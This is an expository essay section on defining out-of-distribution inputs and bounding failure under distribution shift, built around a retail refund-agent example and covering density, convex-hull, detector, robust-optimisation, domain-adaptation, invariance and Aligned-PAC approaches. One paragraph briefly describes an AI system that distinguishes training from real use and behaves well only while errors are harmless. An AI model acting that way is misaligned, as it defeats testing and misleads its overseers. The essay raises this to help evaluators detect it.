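A stricter proposal is to count a case as OOD if it is improbable under the training distribution. For continuous quantities, this means low *probability density*, the probability per unit of the quantity.

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, show with a very small example why this doesn't work. Let the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$. Let the new data follow $N(0,\varepsilon^2)$, which has the same mean but a small standard deviation $\varepsilon$. If $p$ is the density of the training distribution, then $\log p(x)=-\tfrac12\log 2\pi-\tfrac12x^2$. The average of $x^2$ is 1 for the training data and $\varepsilon^2$ for the new data, so

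$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(X)]=-\tfrac12\log 2\pi-\begin{cases}\tfrac12 & \text{if } X\sim N(0,1)\\[2pt] \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2} & \text{if } X\sim N(0,\varepsilon^2).\end{cases}$$

The new points therefore have a higher average log density than the training points. Their average density is also higher, at about 0.40 compared with 0.28 for the training points when $\varepsilon=0.1$.

Suppose real customers write both short and long messages, while a fraudster's program sends thousands of messages that are all almost exactly of average length. No single one of these would look unusual, since each would be closer to the average than most real messages are, but the stream as a whole would be very different from the training distribution. Zhang and Wischik accept density as a reasonable test for *outliers*, which are individually unusual cases, but a case can come from a different distribution without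 being an outlier.

The example explains a result that puzzled researchers. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a model to estimate the density of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that it gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images. They concluded that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

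A region where the training set has no pictures can still have a high density, because in high dimensions nearly all of a distribution can lie away from the place where its density is highest. Suppose a point has 1,000 coordinates that each follow $N(0,1)$ independently. Its squared distance from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1, so its distance is almost always close to $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32. The density at the centre is about $10^{217}$ times the density at that distance, yet one would never see a sample near the centre, because the region there has so little volume. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell around the centre, and Zhang and Wischik quote the comparison of such a distribution to a soap bubble.

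Density also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose that 20% of the shop's orders cost between \$10 and \$20, and 30% cost between \$100 and \$200. The cheap range has 2% of orders per dollar and the expensive range has 0.3%, so the expensive orders have the lower density. On a logarithmic scale, the two ranges are equally wide because each covers a doubling, so the cheap orders have the lower density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that a suitable reversible change of coordinates can give the points any ranking by density, or make the density the same everywhere so that no point stands out. A more accurate density model wouldn't help, since the proof already assumes a perfect one.

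Zhang and Wischik instead recommend comparing the density $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ under a specified alternative with the density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ under the training distribution. Suppose a message is 0.05 standard deviations longer than average. If the alternative is the fraudster's program with $\varepsilon=0.1$, then $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is about 9, which is evidence that the program wrote it. If the alternative is a group of long-winded customers whose messages follow $N(3,1)$, the ratio is about 1/77, which is evidence that an ordinary customer wrote it. The ratio doesn't depend on the units, but the question of whether this particular message is OOD has no answer until someone specifies an alternative.

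### Outside the convex hull

Another proposal is to count a new case as OOD only when it falls outside the *convex hull* of the training data, the region that contains every weighted average of the training points. If we plot each training request by the price of the order and the number of days since delivery, a rubber band stretched around all the points encloses this region. On this proposal, the system *interpolates* when a case falls inside the hull and *extrapolates* when it falls outside.

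With two measurements, this matches what most people mean by unfamiliar. With many, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that nearly every new case falls outside. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to

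$$\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } N>2^{d/2}/d\\ 0 & \text{if } N<2^{d/2}/d.\end{cases}$$

At $d=100$ the threshold is about 11 trillion points, and even a small colour photograph has thousands of dimensions. A point is outside the hull if it goes further than every training point in at least one direction, and in a space with very many dimensions there is almost always such a direction.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same with real pictures. They passed handwritten digits from MNIST, CIFAR images and ImageNet photographs through a network that turns each image into 512 numbers. Using ten of these numbers, chosen at random, between 90% and 95% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. Using thirty, the figures were 14% for MNIST, 1% for ImageNet and about zero for CIFAR. Classifiers handle these standard test images well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that extrapolation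 in this sense is normal and doesn't indicate how well a model will generalise. Defining OOD this way would include nearly all ordinary test cases, so it is no better than a definition that includes nearly all pairs of datasets.

New points can fall outside the convex hull of the training data even in low dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that a distribution can concentrate near its boundary. If all the data lie on a circle, every new point falls outside the hull of the earlier ones, however many there are. The new point is still in the distribution's support, which is the whole circle, because the support includes every case that could have been in the training set and the hull is drawn only around the cases that happened to be sampled.

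Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that Balestriero and colleagues looked in the wrong space. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and studied the activity of 128 artificial neurons just before each network's final decision. A second network compressed these 128 numbers to as few as possible and then reconstructed them. Four or eight numbers were enough for the original network to classify as accurately as before, and in this compressed space most test images lay inside the hull. To show how the choice of space can matter, he describes a stimulus that varies along a line and two neurons that each respond most to a different place on it. A stimulus halfway between two training stimuli is inside their hull on the line. But the neurons' responses change along a curve, so the pair of responses to the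 middle stimulus falls outside the hull of the other two pairs.

Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can mislead. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, and drew them in two dimensions with eight popular methods. The drawings made interpolation look much more common than it was. Bonnasse-Gahot has a partial defence, since he shows that his compressed representations keep the information the network needs for its decision. His experiments cover only two datasets and simple networks, but they show that the same test images can fall inside or outside the hull depending on how they are represented. He doesn't think the hull is the right criterion, and found that closeness to individual training images predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did.

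*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) also finds that test images fall outside the convex hull of the training data, and it distinguishes extrapolation within the scope that the training data define from extrapolation beyond it. This distinction fits ordinary usage better, but applying it requires defining the scope, which was the original problem.

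### Whatever a detector flags

Many developers run an *OOD detector*, a program that scores each input and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. Being flagged does not by itself make an input OOD, because developers often set the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of cases from the training distribution.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the more basic objection that most common detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. These detectors use a classifier that has learned only to tell the training categories apart. Some measure how far the input's *features*, the numbers inside the classifier, are from those of the training cases. Others measure how unsure the classifier is about which category to choose. Learning to separate cats from dogs doesn't require a classifier to learn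 what aeroplanes look like, so it might confidently classify an aeroplane as a dog if the aeroplane happens to have the features it uses to tell dogs from cats.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. A standard feature-based detector had a 0.537 probability of ranking a random out-of-distribution image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two largely overlapped.

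Detectors based on uncertainty flag some in-distribution inputs and miss many OOD ones. ImageNet contains many photographs that show several objects, and classifiers are unsure how to label these even though they come from the training distribution. Classifiers are also often confident about images from outside that distribution. Across 14 models, detectors with thresholds that accepted 95% of in-distribution images also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average. The detectors did worse on text. A language model that classified whether one sentence follows from another was right 96% of the time on its own dataset, but the detectors missed more than 90% of the cases from two other datasets.

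Better measures of uncertainty do not solve this. Statisticians distinguish uncertainty due to ambiguity in the case itself from uncertainty due to having too little data. The second kind seems more useful for detecting OOD inputs, but Li and colleagues point out that it shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited data from the training distribution, it would vanish, and a detector based on it would classify no inputs as OOD.

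Adding a category for "anything else" helps only with things that resemble the examples in it. In another test by Li and colleagues, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category but not hamsters, which are more like porcupines. They found that larger models with broader training are better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, but even the largest they tried had some errors that no detector using its features could remove.

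Even a detector that correctly recognised unfamiliar inputs might not predict failure. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) trained classifiers on artificial radar images and tested them on other inputs, including real radar images, ordinary photographs and random noise. How strongly a detector flagged a dataset correlated poorly with whether the classifiers could still classify it correctly. If "OOD" meant "flagged", a claim that the refund agent fails on OOD requests could be false because the detector had flagged requests that the agent handles well.

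### A reference distribution and a description

Under each of these proposals, whether a situation is OOD depends on more than the situation itself. *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data* notes that a sample can be OOD for one dataset and in-distribution for another. The density and hull examples show that OOD status can also change with the description, even when the dataset stays the same.

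We can write both choices down. Let $P$ be the reference distribution and $Q$ the distribution of situations in the new environment. Let $\phi$ be the *description*, a rule that reduces each situation to the features that matter for the claim, such as its language. Portuguese requests are then OOD in the sense of lying outside the support if

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\phi(x)=\text{Portuguese}]=0\quad\text{and}\quad\Pr_{x\sim Q}[\phi(x)=\text{Portuguese}]>0.$$

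For the Christmas surge, $\phi$ would be the payment method, and the claim would be that one of its values has become thirty times as common. How to measure the overall distance between $P$ and $Q$ is a further choice.

Whether an environment counts as out-of-distribution depends heavily on how much detail $\phi$ keeps. Nearly every long message is new to the training set if $\phi$ keeps the exact wording, while no refund request is new if $\phi$ keeps only whether the right answer is to grant or refuse it. Neither extreme helps much in predicting what the agent will do. The best description usually keeps the details that there is reason to think the agent's behaviour depends on.

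*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of systems that generate images, describes each image by a list of concepts and calls an image OOD if no training image has the same list. An image is *compositionally* OOD if each concept occurred at its place in the list during training, but never in this combination. A Portuguese request about a gift card would be an example if the refund agent had seen Portuguese requests about other orders and English requests about gift cards. An image is *positionally* OOD if some concept never occurred at its place in the list, but the training data include the same concepts in a different order. An example would be a customer who orders trousers and receives a shirt, if every mix-up in training involved a customer who ordered a shirt and received trousers.

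For an agent, the description may also need to include the consequences of its actions. *distributional shifts*, a page on the forum LessWrong, points out that wrong answers usually do no harm in training but can do harm in use, even if the distribution of inputs stays the same. In training, the refund agent might send its refunds to a dummy payment system, while in the real shop the same command moves real money. These two environments differ if $\phi$ covers consequences, but not if it covers only the messages the agent receives. The page warns that a system might tell the two apart and behave well only while errors are harmless. It could do this only if some input differed between them, perhaps a realistic account number, so a detailed enough description of its inputs would also reveal a shift.

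$Q$ also depends on the agent, because the agent's actions affect which situations it reaches. The safest approach is to specify the environment and the reference distribution, then record which situations each agent reaches.

### The reference distribution of a language model

The retailer has a record of its own training requests, but it built the agent from a language model that another company had already trained. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) describes a mathematical characterisation of OOD data for natural language as still elusive. One reason is that language models have several candidate reference distributions.

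Developers usually train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code. It then learns from examples of good answers, from ratings of its own answers, and from tasks that a program can score. The retailer's refund training comes last. The data from the first stage almost certainly includes something close to a Portuguese complaint about a late parcel, and the data from the middle stages may too, but the refund training data does not.

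Pooling all the stages into one distribution wouldn't settle whether the complaint is OOD. In the first stage, the training target for a complaint is whatever came next on the web page, which could be another customer's angry reply. The model may therefore have read thousands of Portuguese complaints without once seeing the decision that this shop's rules require. In that case, the complaint is inside the support of the pooled distribution if $\phi$ covers only the message, but outside it if $\phi$ also covers the correct decision. Pooling also discards the order of the stages, which matters because later training can change behavior the model learned earlier.

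Which training stage to compare against depends on the claim. A claim that the agent will misunderstand Portuguese should be compared against the general text, where Portuguese is common, so the prediction looks weak. A claim that the agent will apply the shop's rules less reliably in Portuguese should be compared against the retailer's own training, where every example is in English. People making either claim might say that the agent "will fail out of distribution on Portuguese requests", but a single test could prove one claim right and the other wrong.

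Outsiders also usually can't check what an agent was trained on, because companies rarely publish the full training data of their leading models. If the agent handles Portuguese refunds well, a critic can say that the data must have included similar ones, and if it handles them badly, that they were out of distribution. When nobody outside the company can look at the data, neither result can refute the claim that the agent fails out of distribution. Publishing the data would help but wouldn't be enough. People could search it for an exact sentence, but finding every case *similar* to a given request requires a measure of similarity, which depends on how the cases are described.

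Researchers can avoid much of this by controlling the training data themselves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses strings of letters and a few operations on them. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and another moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes NCCY and then CCYN. A test is in-distribution if it uses the same operations as training, partially OOD if only some of its operations occurred in training, and OOD if none did. These categories are exact because the experimenters chose what went into training. The drawback is that moving letters around is very different from deciding refunds.

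A tester using a commercial model can still control the last stage of training. The retailer can leave every order above \$300 out of its own training data and then test the agent on such orders, which are OOD by construction relative to that data. The tester should report the model version, because the developer may add similar cases to the next version's training data, and should state that the reference is the refund training. An agent that fails on the expensive orders has failed to extend the retailer's rules from cheap orders to expensive ones, even if the underlying model had read about expensive orders many times.

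## Limiting the environments a claim covers

Leaving orders above \$300 out of training gives the retailer one new environment to test. Most warnings concern many environments at once, such as every shop "sufficiently different" from the one the agent learned in, so somebody has to decide which shops those are. They could set a maximum distance from the training distribution, or name a single new shop and compare its messages with the old ones. They could also state which parts of the world may change, or write down a large collection of requirements and test a random sample of them. Each approach makes it possible to prove or refute something about the agent, but leaves out environments that a critic may care about.

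### Every distribution within a set distance

A retailer who expects the mix of requests to change, but doesn't know how, can ask how badly the agent would do under the worst mix within some distance of the training one. Researchers in *distributionally robust optimisation* study this kind of question. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write the general problem as

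$$\inf_{x}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(x,Z)],$$

where $x$ is a decision (here, which agent to use), $Z$ is the situation that comes up, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of distributions that the decision should withstand. They trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 analysed a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can have the same mean and variance, so a set defined this way includes many implausible ones. More recent work often uses all the distributions in a neighbourhood of a reference distribution $P$ instead.

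A common measure for this purpose is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If situations come in kinds $i$, the set contains every $Q$ with

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\sum_i Q(i)\ln\frac{Q(i)}{P(i)}\leq r.$$

Take $r=0.1$, and suppose that one request in a million comes with a forged court order. The cheapest way to raise the probability of such requests from $a$ to $b$ is to scale down everything else in proportion, which gives a divergence of

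$$b\ln\frac{b}{a}+(1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a}.$$

With $a=10^{-6}$, this reaches 0.1 when $b$ is about 0.012. Within a radius of 0.1, forged court orders can therefore rise from one request in a million to about one in 84. The Christmas surge is outside that radius, because raising gift-card orders from 1% to 30% gives a divergence of about 0.78.

A Portuguese request has probability zero in the retailer's training data. If $Q$ gives it any positive probability, the ratio inside the logarithm has a zero denominator and the divergence is infinite, so no finite radius is large enough to include $Q$. An agent that pays every Portuguese forger therefore has the same worst case over this set as an otherwise identical agent that pays none.

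A bound on the error rate across this set also adds little to what is known about the agent from its error rate in training. Kuhn and colleagues report that keeping the probability of an event below some level throughout a KL neighbourhood is equivalent to keeping it below a stricter level under the reference distribution alone. If each decision is either right or wrong, an agent with a 1% error rate in training has a worst-case error rate of about 8% for $r=0.1$, whichever requests it gets wrong. Claiming that no distribution within 0.1 pushes the error rate above 8% is therefore equivalent to claiming that the rate in training is at most about 1%, which can be checked with an ordinary test set. The bound can help a retailer plan for seasonal swings, but it provides no evidence about how the agent handles anything new.

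Other distances do allow new situations. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the formula gives what Kuhn and colleagues call the likelihood ambiguity set. With the same radius, it allows up to $1-e^{-0.1}$, or about 9.5%, of requests to be of kinds that never occurred in training. But it doesn't restrict what those requests are like, so they could all be ones the agent decides wrongly. Since every agent decides some possible requests wrongly, the claim that some distribution in this set pushes the error rate above 9% is true of every agent and therefore vacuous.

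The *Wasserstein distance* avoids this by measuring how far probability moves as well as how much of it moves, so it allows new situations that are close enough to old ones. The retailer then has to decide how far an English request is from its Portuguese translation. If that distance is 1, a radius of 0.1 allows a tenth of all requests to become Portuguese, and if it is 0.2, the same radius allows half. Combining the Wasserstein distance with the KL divergence brings back the earlier restriction. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) limits a weighted sum of the Wasserstein distance and the KL divergence from past observations, and proves that any positive weight on the KL divergence gives zero probability to everything outside the points already observed. If those points are exact messages, this excludes even an English request with new wording.

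The radius needs a justification too. Kuhn and colleagues describe letting it shrink towards zero as data accumulate, so that the answer approaches the one for the true distribution. This makes sense if the worry is that a limited sample misrepresents the retailer's present customers. It doesn't help if the retailer opens a shop in Brazil, because more English data would shrink the radius without making Brazilian customers more like the existing ones.

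### A bound for one named environment

If the retailer already has a particular shop in mind, it can collect some of that shop's messages before anybody has worked out the right answers to them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, show what such messages can establish. They call the training environment the *source* and the new one the *target*. For any rule $h$ in a class of rules $H$, apart from an allowance for sampling error, they prove that

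$$\varepsilon_T(h)\leq\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d(S,T)+\lambda,$$

where $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the error rates in the source and the target.

The middle term measures how different the two sets of messages look to rules in $H$. Take two rules and find how often they disagree about a refund in the old shop and in the new one. Half the discrepancy $d$ is the largest difference between these two figures for any pair of rules. The last term is the lowest combined error rate that any single rule in $H$ achieves,

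$$\lambda=\min_{h\in H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\big].$$

The proof compares the agent with the rule that achieves this minimum. If both are usually right in the old shop, they usually agree there. A small discrepancy means that they also usually agree in the new shop. If that rule is usually right there, the agent must be too. For example, if the agent is wrong on 2% of English requests, half the discrepancy is 5 percentage points, and $\lambda$ is 3 points, then the agent is wrong on at most 10% of requests in the new shop.

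Unlike the KL divergence, the discrepancy depends only on messages, so the retailer can estimate it without knowing any right answers in the new shop. In effect, the retailer trains a classifier to tell the two shops' messages apart, and the better it can do so, the larger the discrepancy. But the allowance for sampling error can be large, depending on the *VC dimension* of $H$, a measure of how flexible the rules are. With a VC dimension of only 10 and 100,000 messages from each shop, the allowance at 95% confidence is about 20 percentage points.

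Flexible rules also make the discrepancy itself large. A language model could easily follow either of two rules that agree on every English request and disagree on every Portuguese one. If $H$ includes both, half the discrepancy is 1, so the bound doesn't rule out the agent being wrong on every Portuguese request. Because the bound is only an upper limit on error, it can refute a claim that the agent will fail in Portuguese but can't confirm one.

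Estimating $\lambda$, however, requires the right answers in the target, because $\lambda$ includes $\varepsilon_T$. If the retailer had a representative sample of Portuguese requests with their right answers, it could measure the agent's error rate directly and wouldn't need the bound.

A better training method can't make up for the missing information. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner that sees cases with their right answers from the source and cases without them from the target. One of their constructions can be adapted to refunds. Suppose that every order in the old shop costs an odd number of dollars and every refund there should be refused, while every order in the new shop costs an even number and every refund there should be granted. The agent can only use a price cut-off, granting refunds below it and refusing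 the rest. Odd and even prices alternate, so any price range contains nearly the same share of orders in both shops, and the discrepancy is close to zero. The right answer for a given price hasn't changed either, because no price occurs in both shops. Yet the agent that is perfect in the old shop wrongly refuses every refund in the new one.

In this example $\lambda$ is close to 1, but the learner couldn't have known that. If the new shop refused every refund, as the old one did, $\lambda$ would be 0 and the learner would have received the same data. Whatever rule it chooses, its error rates under the two possibilities add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time under at least one of them. Collecting more data of the same kinds would not change this.

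A low $\lambda$ is not enough on its own either. Suppose an old shop grants all refunds except those on orders between the 85th and 95th percentiles in price. An agent trained there with the best single cut-off refuses refunds above the 85th percentile, so it is wrong only on the most expensive 5% of orders. A new shop then opens that sells only goods from that top 5%. If it grants refunds on them, the agent is always wrong, and giving the most expensive orders more weight in training would have fixed this. If it refuses them, the agent is always right, and the same reweighting would have made it always wrong. In both cases $\lambda$ is low, at 10% and 5%, but the discrepancy is 95% of its maximum. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that a learner in this setting needs both a small discrepancy and a small $\lambda$, and that assuming the right answers stay the same (covariate shift) can't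 replace either condition.

The bound is therefore useful when the retailer has independent reason to believe that $\lambda$ is small. For example, it might know that the Brazilian shop will apply the same rules and that a bilingual clerk handles both kinds of customer well. That is decent evidence that one rule can work in both shops, although the agent may not be able to learn the clerk's rule.

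### Changes that leave the right answer's causes alone

Distances between distributions don't depend on why something changed. Another approach is to allow very large changes, but only to parts of the world that don't determine the right answer.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with a program that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most of the camels in deserts, so it learns to recognise the background and fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from several places, and cows appear on grass 80% of the time in one and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass varies from place to place, but the link between cows and their shape does not, so a program that relies on shape should do better somewhere new. Researchers usually mix all the photographs together,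 which destroys the information about which links vary.

They want a predictor $f$ with a low value of

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}}R^e(f),$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ is very broad, and they remark that it could include environments in which we switch off the Sun. What limits it is a causal model. An *intervention* changes how some variable in the model gets its value, and $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains the results of interventions on everything except the way the right answer depends on its causes.

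Their main example has three variables, which could describe refunds for damaged goods. Let $X_1$ be the damage, $Y$ the refund due, and $X_2$ a figure that a clerk enters in the accounts afterwards, each measured from its average:

$$X_1\leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+N(0,1).$$

The damage causes the refund, and the refund causes the clerk's entry. If $\sigma^2=10$, the best linear prediction of the refund $Y$ gives the damage a weight of 1/11 and the clerk's entry a weight of 10/11. Its average squared error is 0.91, while a prediction from the damage alone has an error of 10. An agent trained on past records would learn to rely mostly on the clerk's entry. In a shop where the software sets that entry to 1,000,000 by default, this agent would pay about \$909,000. The rule that uses only the damage, with a weight of 1, isn't affected,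 and Arjovsky and colleagues observe that it is the only rule whose worst-case error is finite.

Even here they must also limit the random variation in $Y$. If it could be arbitrarily large, every rule would have an infinite worst-case error, so the claim that this agent has one would be vacuous.

Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation of the inputs for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) explains that a predictor that relies only on the causes of the right answer is robust to unseen interventions, provided that no environment, in training or later, interferes with how the right answer comes about. This condition excludes the malicious shop that runs a copy of the agent and requires the opposite of its decision. Unfortunately, it also excludes the shop that shortens its return window in January, unless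 the agent receives the return policy as an input, in which case the policy is one of the causes that may change.

The main published criticism is that the method often needs more training environments than anybody has. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) analyses a linear version in which some features have a stable link to the right answer and others have a link that varies with the environment. The method finds the right predictor if there are more training environments than dimensions in the varying features. Otherwise it relies on the varying features, and there is a predictor that uses only those features and has a lower training error than the best invariant one. If shops differ in 20 such ways, the retailer needs data from at least 21 shops. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that there may be several invariant predictors, and the one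 that does best in training can do poorly in a new environment.

Results with real data have also been disappointing. Li and colleagues cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which no method designed for new domains reliably beat ordinary training with well-chosen settings. Both criticisms concern how to find an invariant predictor from limited data. The class of environments remains well defined, and a tester who finds that the agent's payments follow the clerk's entry has shown that the agent fails in a specific environment in that class. The harder problem for the retailer is knowing the causal model, because the columns in real records aren't labeled as causes or effects of the right answer.

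### Drawing requirements at random

The three approaches so far apply a single measure of loss everywhere. But a shop has many requirements, such as paying what it owes, refusing forgeries and replying politely to angry customers. It would tolerate a different amount of failure in each, and a good record on parcels shouldn't compensate for paying forgers.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose a framework for this called *Aligned-PAC learning*, after the PAC model of learning from a single distribution. A requirement, which they call a *proxy*, consists of a loss function $\ell$, a distribution $D$ of examples, and the highest acceptable average loss $\tau$. For the refund agent, one requirement might use forged requests as its examples, count a loss of 1 for each that the agent approves, and accept an average loss of at most 0.001. Requirements come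 from a distribution $\mathcal{T}$, and the aim is to find a system $h$ that minimises the probability of violating one:

$$\Pr_{(\ell,D,\tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(h,x)]>\tau\Big].$$

They illustrate this with self-driving cars. A system that learns to imitate human drivers can lower its average loss by predicting their position on a wide road more accurately, even if it becomes worse at avoiding rare hazards. If avoiding hazards is a separate requirement, better imitation on wide roads can't offset a collision. The designers can also give that requirement any weight they like in $\mathcal{T}$, however rare hazards are on real roads. In the KL neighbourhood, forgeries that made up one in a million requests could rise to only 1.2% of them, but here the retailer can write a requirement whose examples are all forgeries, including Portuguese ones.

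The idea of drawing environments from a distribution is older. Li and colleagues' guarantee about the average error rate in new shops includes a term that depends only on the number of training shops, not on how many requests come from each. At 95% confidence, bringing that term below ten percentage points takes about 2,000 shops. Aligned-PAC extends the idea by letting the loss and the acceptable level vary along with the data.

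A developer can train on some requirements and then check whether success extends to others. Let $r_t(h)$ be the true average loss of the system on requirement $t$. For any distribution $\mathcal{Q}$ over requirements, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the risk as the average squared violation,

$$R(h;\mathcal{Q})=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{Q}}\big[\max\{r_t(h)-\tau_t,\,0\}^2\big],$$

with all losses and thresholds between 0 and 1. The *mis-alignment gap* is the risk on the whole population of requirements minus the risk on the training ones:

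$$G(h)=R(h;\mathcal{T})-R(h;\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{tr}}).$$

A large positive gap means the training requirements made the system look better than it is. A small gap is reassuring only if the training risk is also small, since a system that violates every requirement equally has a gap of zero.

Their Theorem 1 gives a simple way to estimate the gap. The tester draws $N$ fresh requirements, runs the system on $k$ examples of each, and averages the squared violations. The tester then does the same for $N$ random draws from the training requirements, again with fresh examples, and subtracts the second average from the first. The estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true gap with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

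$$N=\left\lceil\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right\rceil\quad\text{and}\quad k=\left\lceil\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right\rceil.$$

For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence ($\epsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$), the tester needs $N=3{,}506$ fresh requirements and $k=10$ examples of each. The training requirements need another 35,060 examples, so the total is $2Nk=70{,}120$. A program could generate the examples, but somebody has to produce 3,506 requirements, each with its own way of scoring the agent.

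An error of 0.1 is also large relative to the gap, because the gap uses squared violations. Suppose the agent meets every training requirement but exceeds the acceptable loss on every other requirement by 0.3, for example by mishandling 32% of cases where the limit is 2%. If the training requirements are a negligible share of the population, its gap is 0.09. An estimate within 0.1 of that could be zero, and a perfect agent could get the same estimate. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 350,563 fresh requirements and about 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a method whose total number of examples grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon^3$, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate in general. The number of requirements still grows with $1/\epsilon^2$.

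They also offer a test that needs far fewer examples because it doesn't measure the gap. The tester accepts the system only if its average loss is within the limit on every requirement in the sample. With 35 examples of each of 60 requirements (2,100 in all), a system that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on more than 10% of requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing. This test seems more practical for a retailer. But it can also reject good systems, because one that only just meets its limits will exceed some of them by chance. And a system that passes could still badly violate up to 10% of the requirements, possibly including the one about forgeries, unless the retailer tests that one separately.

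All of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's guarantees are relative to the chosen distribution $\mathcal{T}$, and they acknowledge that they have no general method for making it represent what people want. Even thousands of requirements may be near-duplicates and leave out important matters. They suggest that an AI system could generate requirements, but note that it might have the same blind spots as the system under test. The tests apply to a system that is fixed in advance, so a retailer who repairs the agent after seeing the results needs new requirements to test it again. They also leave open when *training* on some requirements leads to success on others. Their training method repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements that a system still violates. Its guarantee covers only the training requirements and assumes that the optimiser finds a good enough model each time.

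The framework also leaves out any requirement for which nobody can produce examples. Testing how the agent handles forged requests is easy because the tester can write some. Testing whether an agent can run a real power grid safely during a war would require a war or a convincing simulation of one.

### "The dangerous environment isn't in your class"

A critic can make the same objection to all of these classes. Each guarantee assumes that it covers the environment where the agent would do serious harm, and nothing in the mathematics shows that it does. A retailer could prove that the agent does well in every shop within some distance, and the agent could still fail in a shop just outside it.

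This is true, and the retailer can't solve it by covering every environment, because every agent fails in some environment. Widening the class causes difficulties well before that point. Yu and colleagues note that it is hard for one model to cope with several shifts at once, even when it could cope with each separately. The critic has to be specific too, since "the agent will fail outside your class" is as empty as "the agent will fail out of distribution" without some idea of where outside the class the failure will occur.

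The retailer can reply that a class can include environments nobody has thought of. The causal model covers a shop whose accounting field contains 1,000,000 without anyone having to foresee that software fault. If a program generates requirements at random, the agent will also face many that its developers never imagined. The objection is therefore weaker than it sounds if the critic means only that reality will produce surprises, because many surprises are new combinations or new values of things the class already allows to vary.

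Experience can also show whether the class was well chosen. Suppose the retailer publishes its class in January, and by December the agent has caused 20 serious losses. If 15 of them happened in environments outside the class, the guarantee may have been true but was of little use. The retailer would also have 15 examples of what to include in the next class. If only one happened outside, the retailer has some reason to trust the class for the following year, at least in similar shops.

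This reply works for refunds because a shop can survive 20 losses and learn from them. It is much weaker for an agent that controls a power grid, where the first failure outside the class might be irreversible. Correcting the class after a failure, as the retailer does, would then be too late, so the developer needs a reason in advance to think that the class includes the dangerous environments. The critic should say what feature of those environments would make this agent fail and a better one succeed, even if they can't describe the environments in full.

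## What counts as failure in an unfamiliar environment

Suppose the critic and the retailer have agreed on the environment. The agent will receive 500 Portuguese requests, drawn at random from a Brazilian shop's messages. They can still disagree about whether the agent failed, because they haven't said what it should do with those requests.

A critic who decides what counts as failure after seeing the results can call anything a failure. If the agent pays a doubtful claim, the critic can say it was careless with the shop's money. If it refuses, the critic can say it was unhelpful, and if it passes the claim to a clerk, that it didn't do its job. The construction that made the bare claim about environments empty works here too. For any policy $\pi$, one can write a scoring rule that gives 0 to whatever $\pi$ does and 1 to everything else, without changing the shop.

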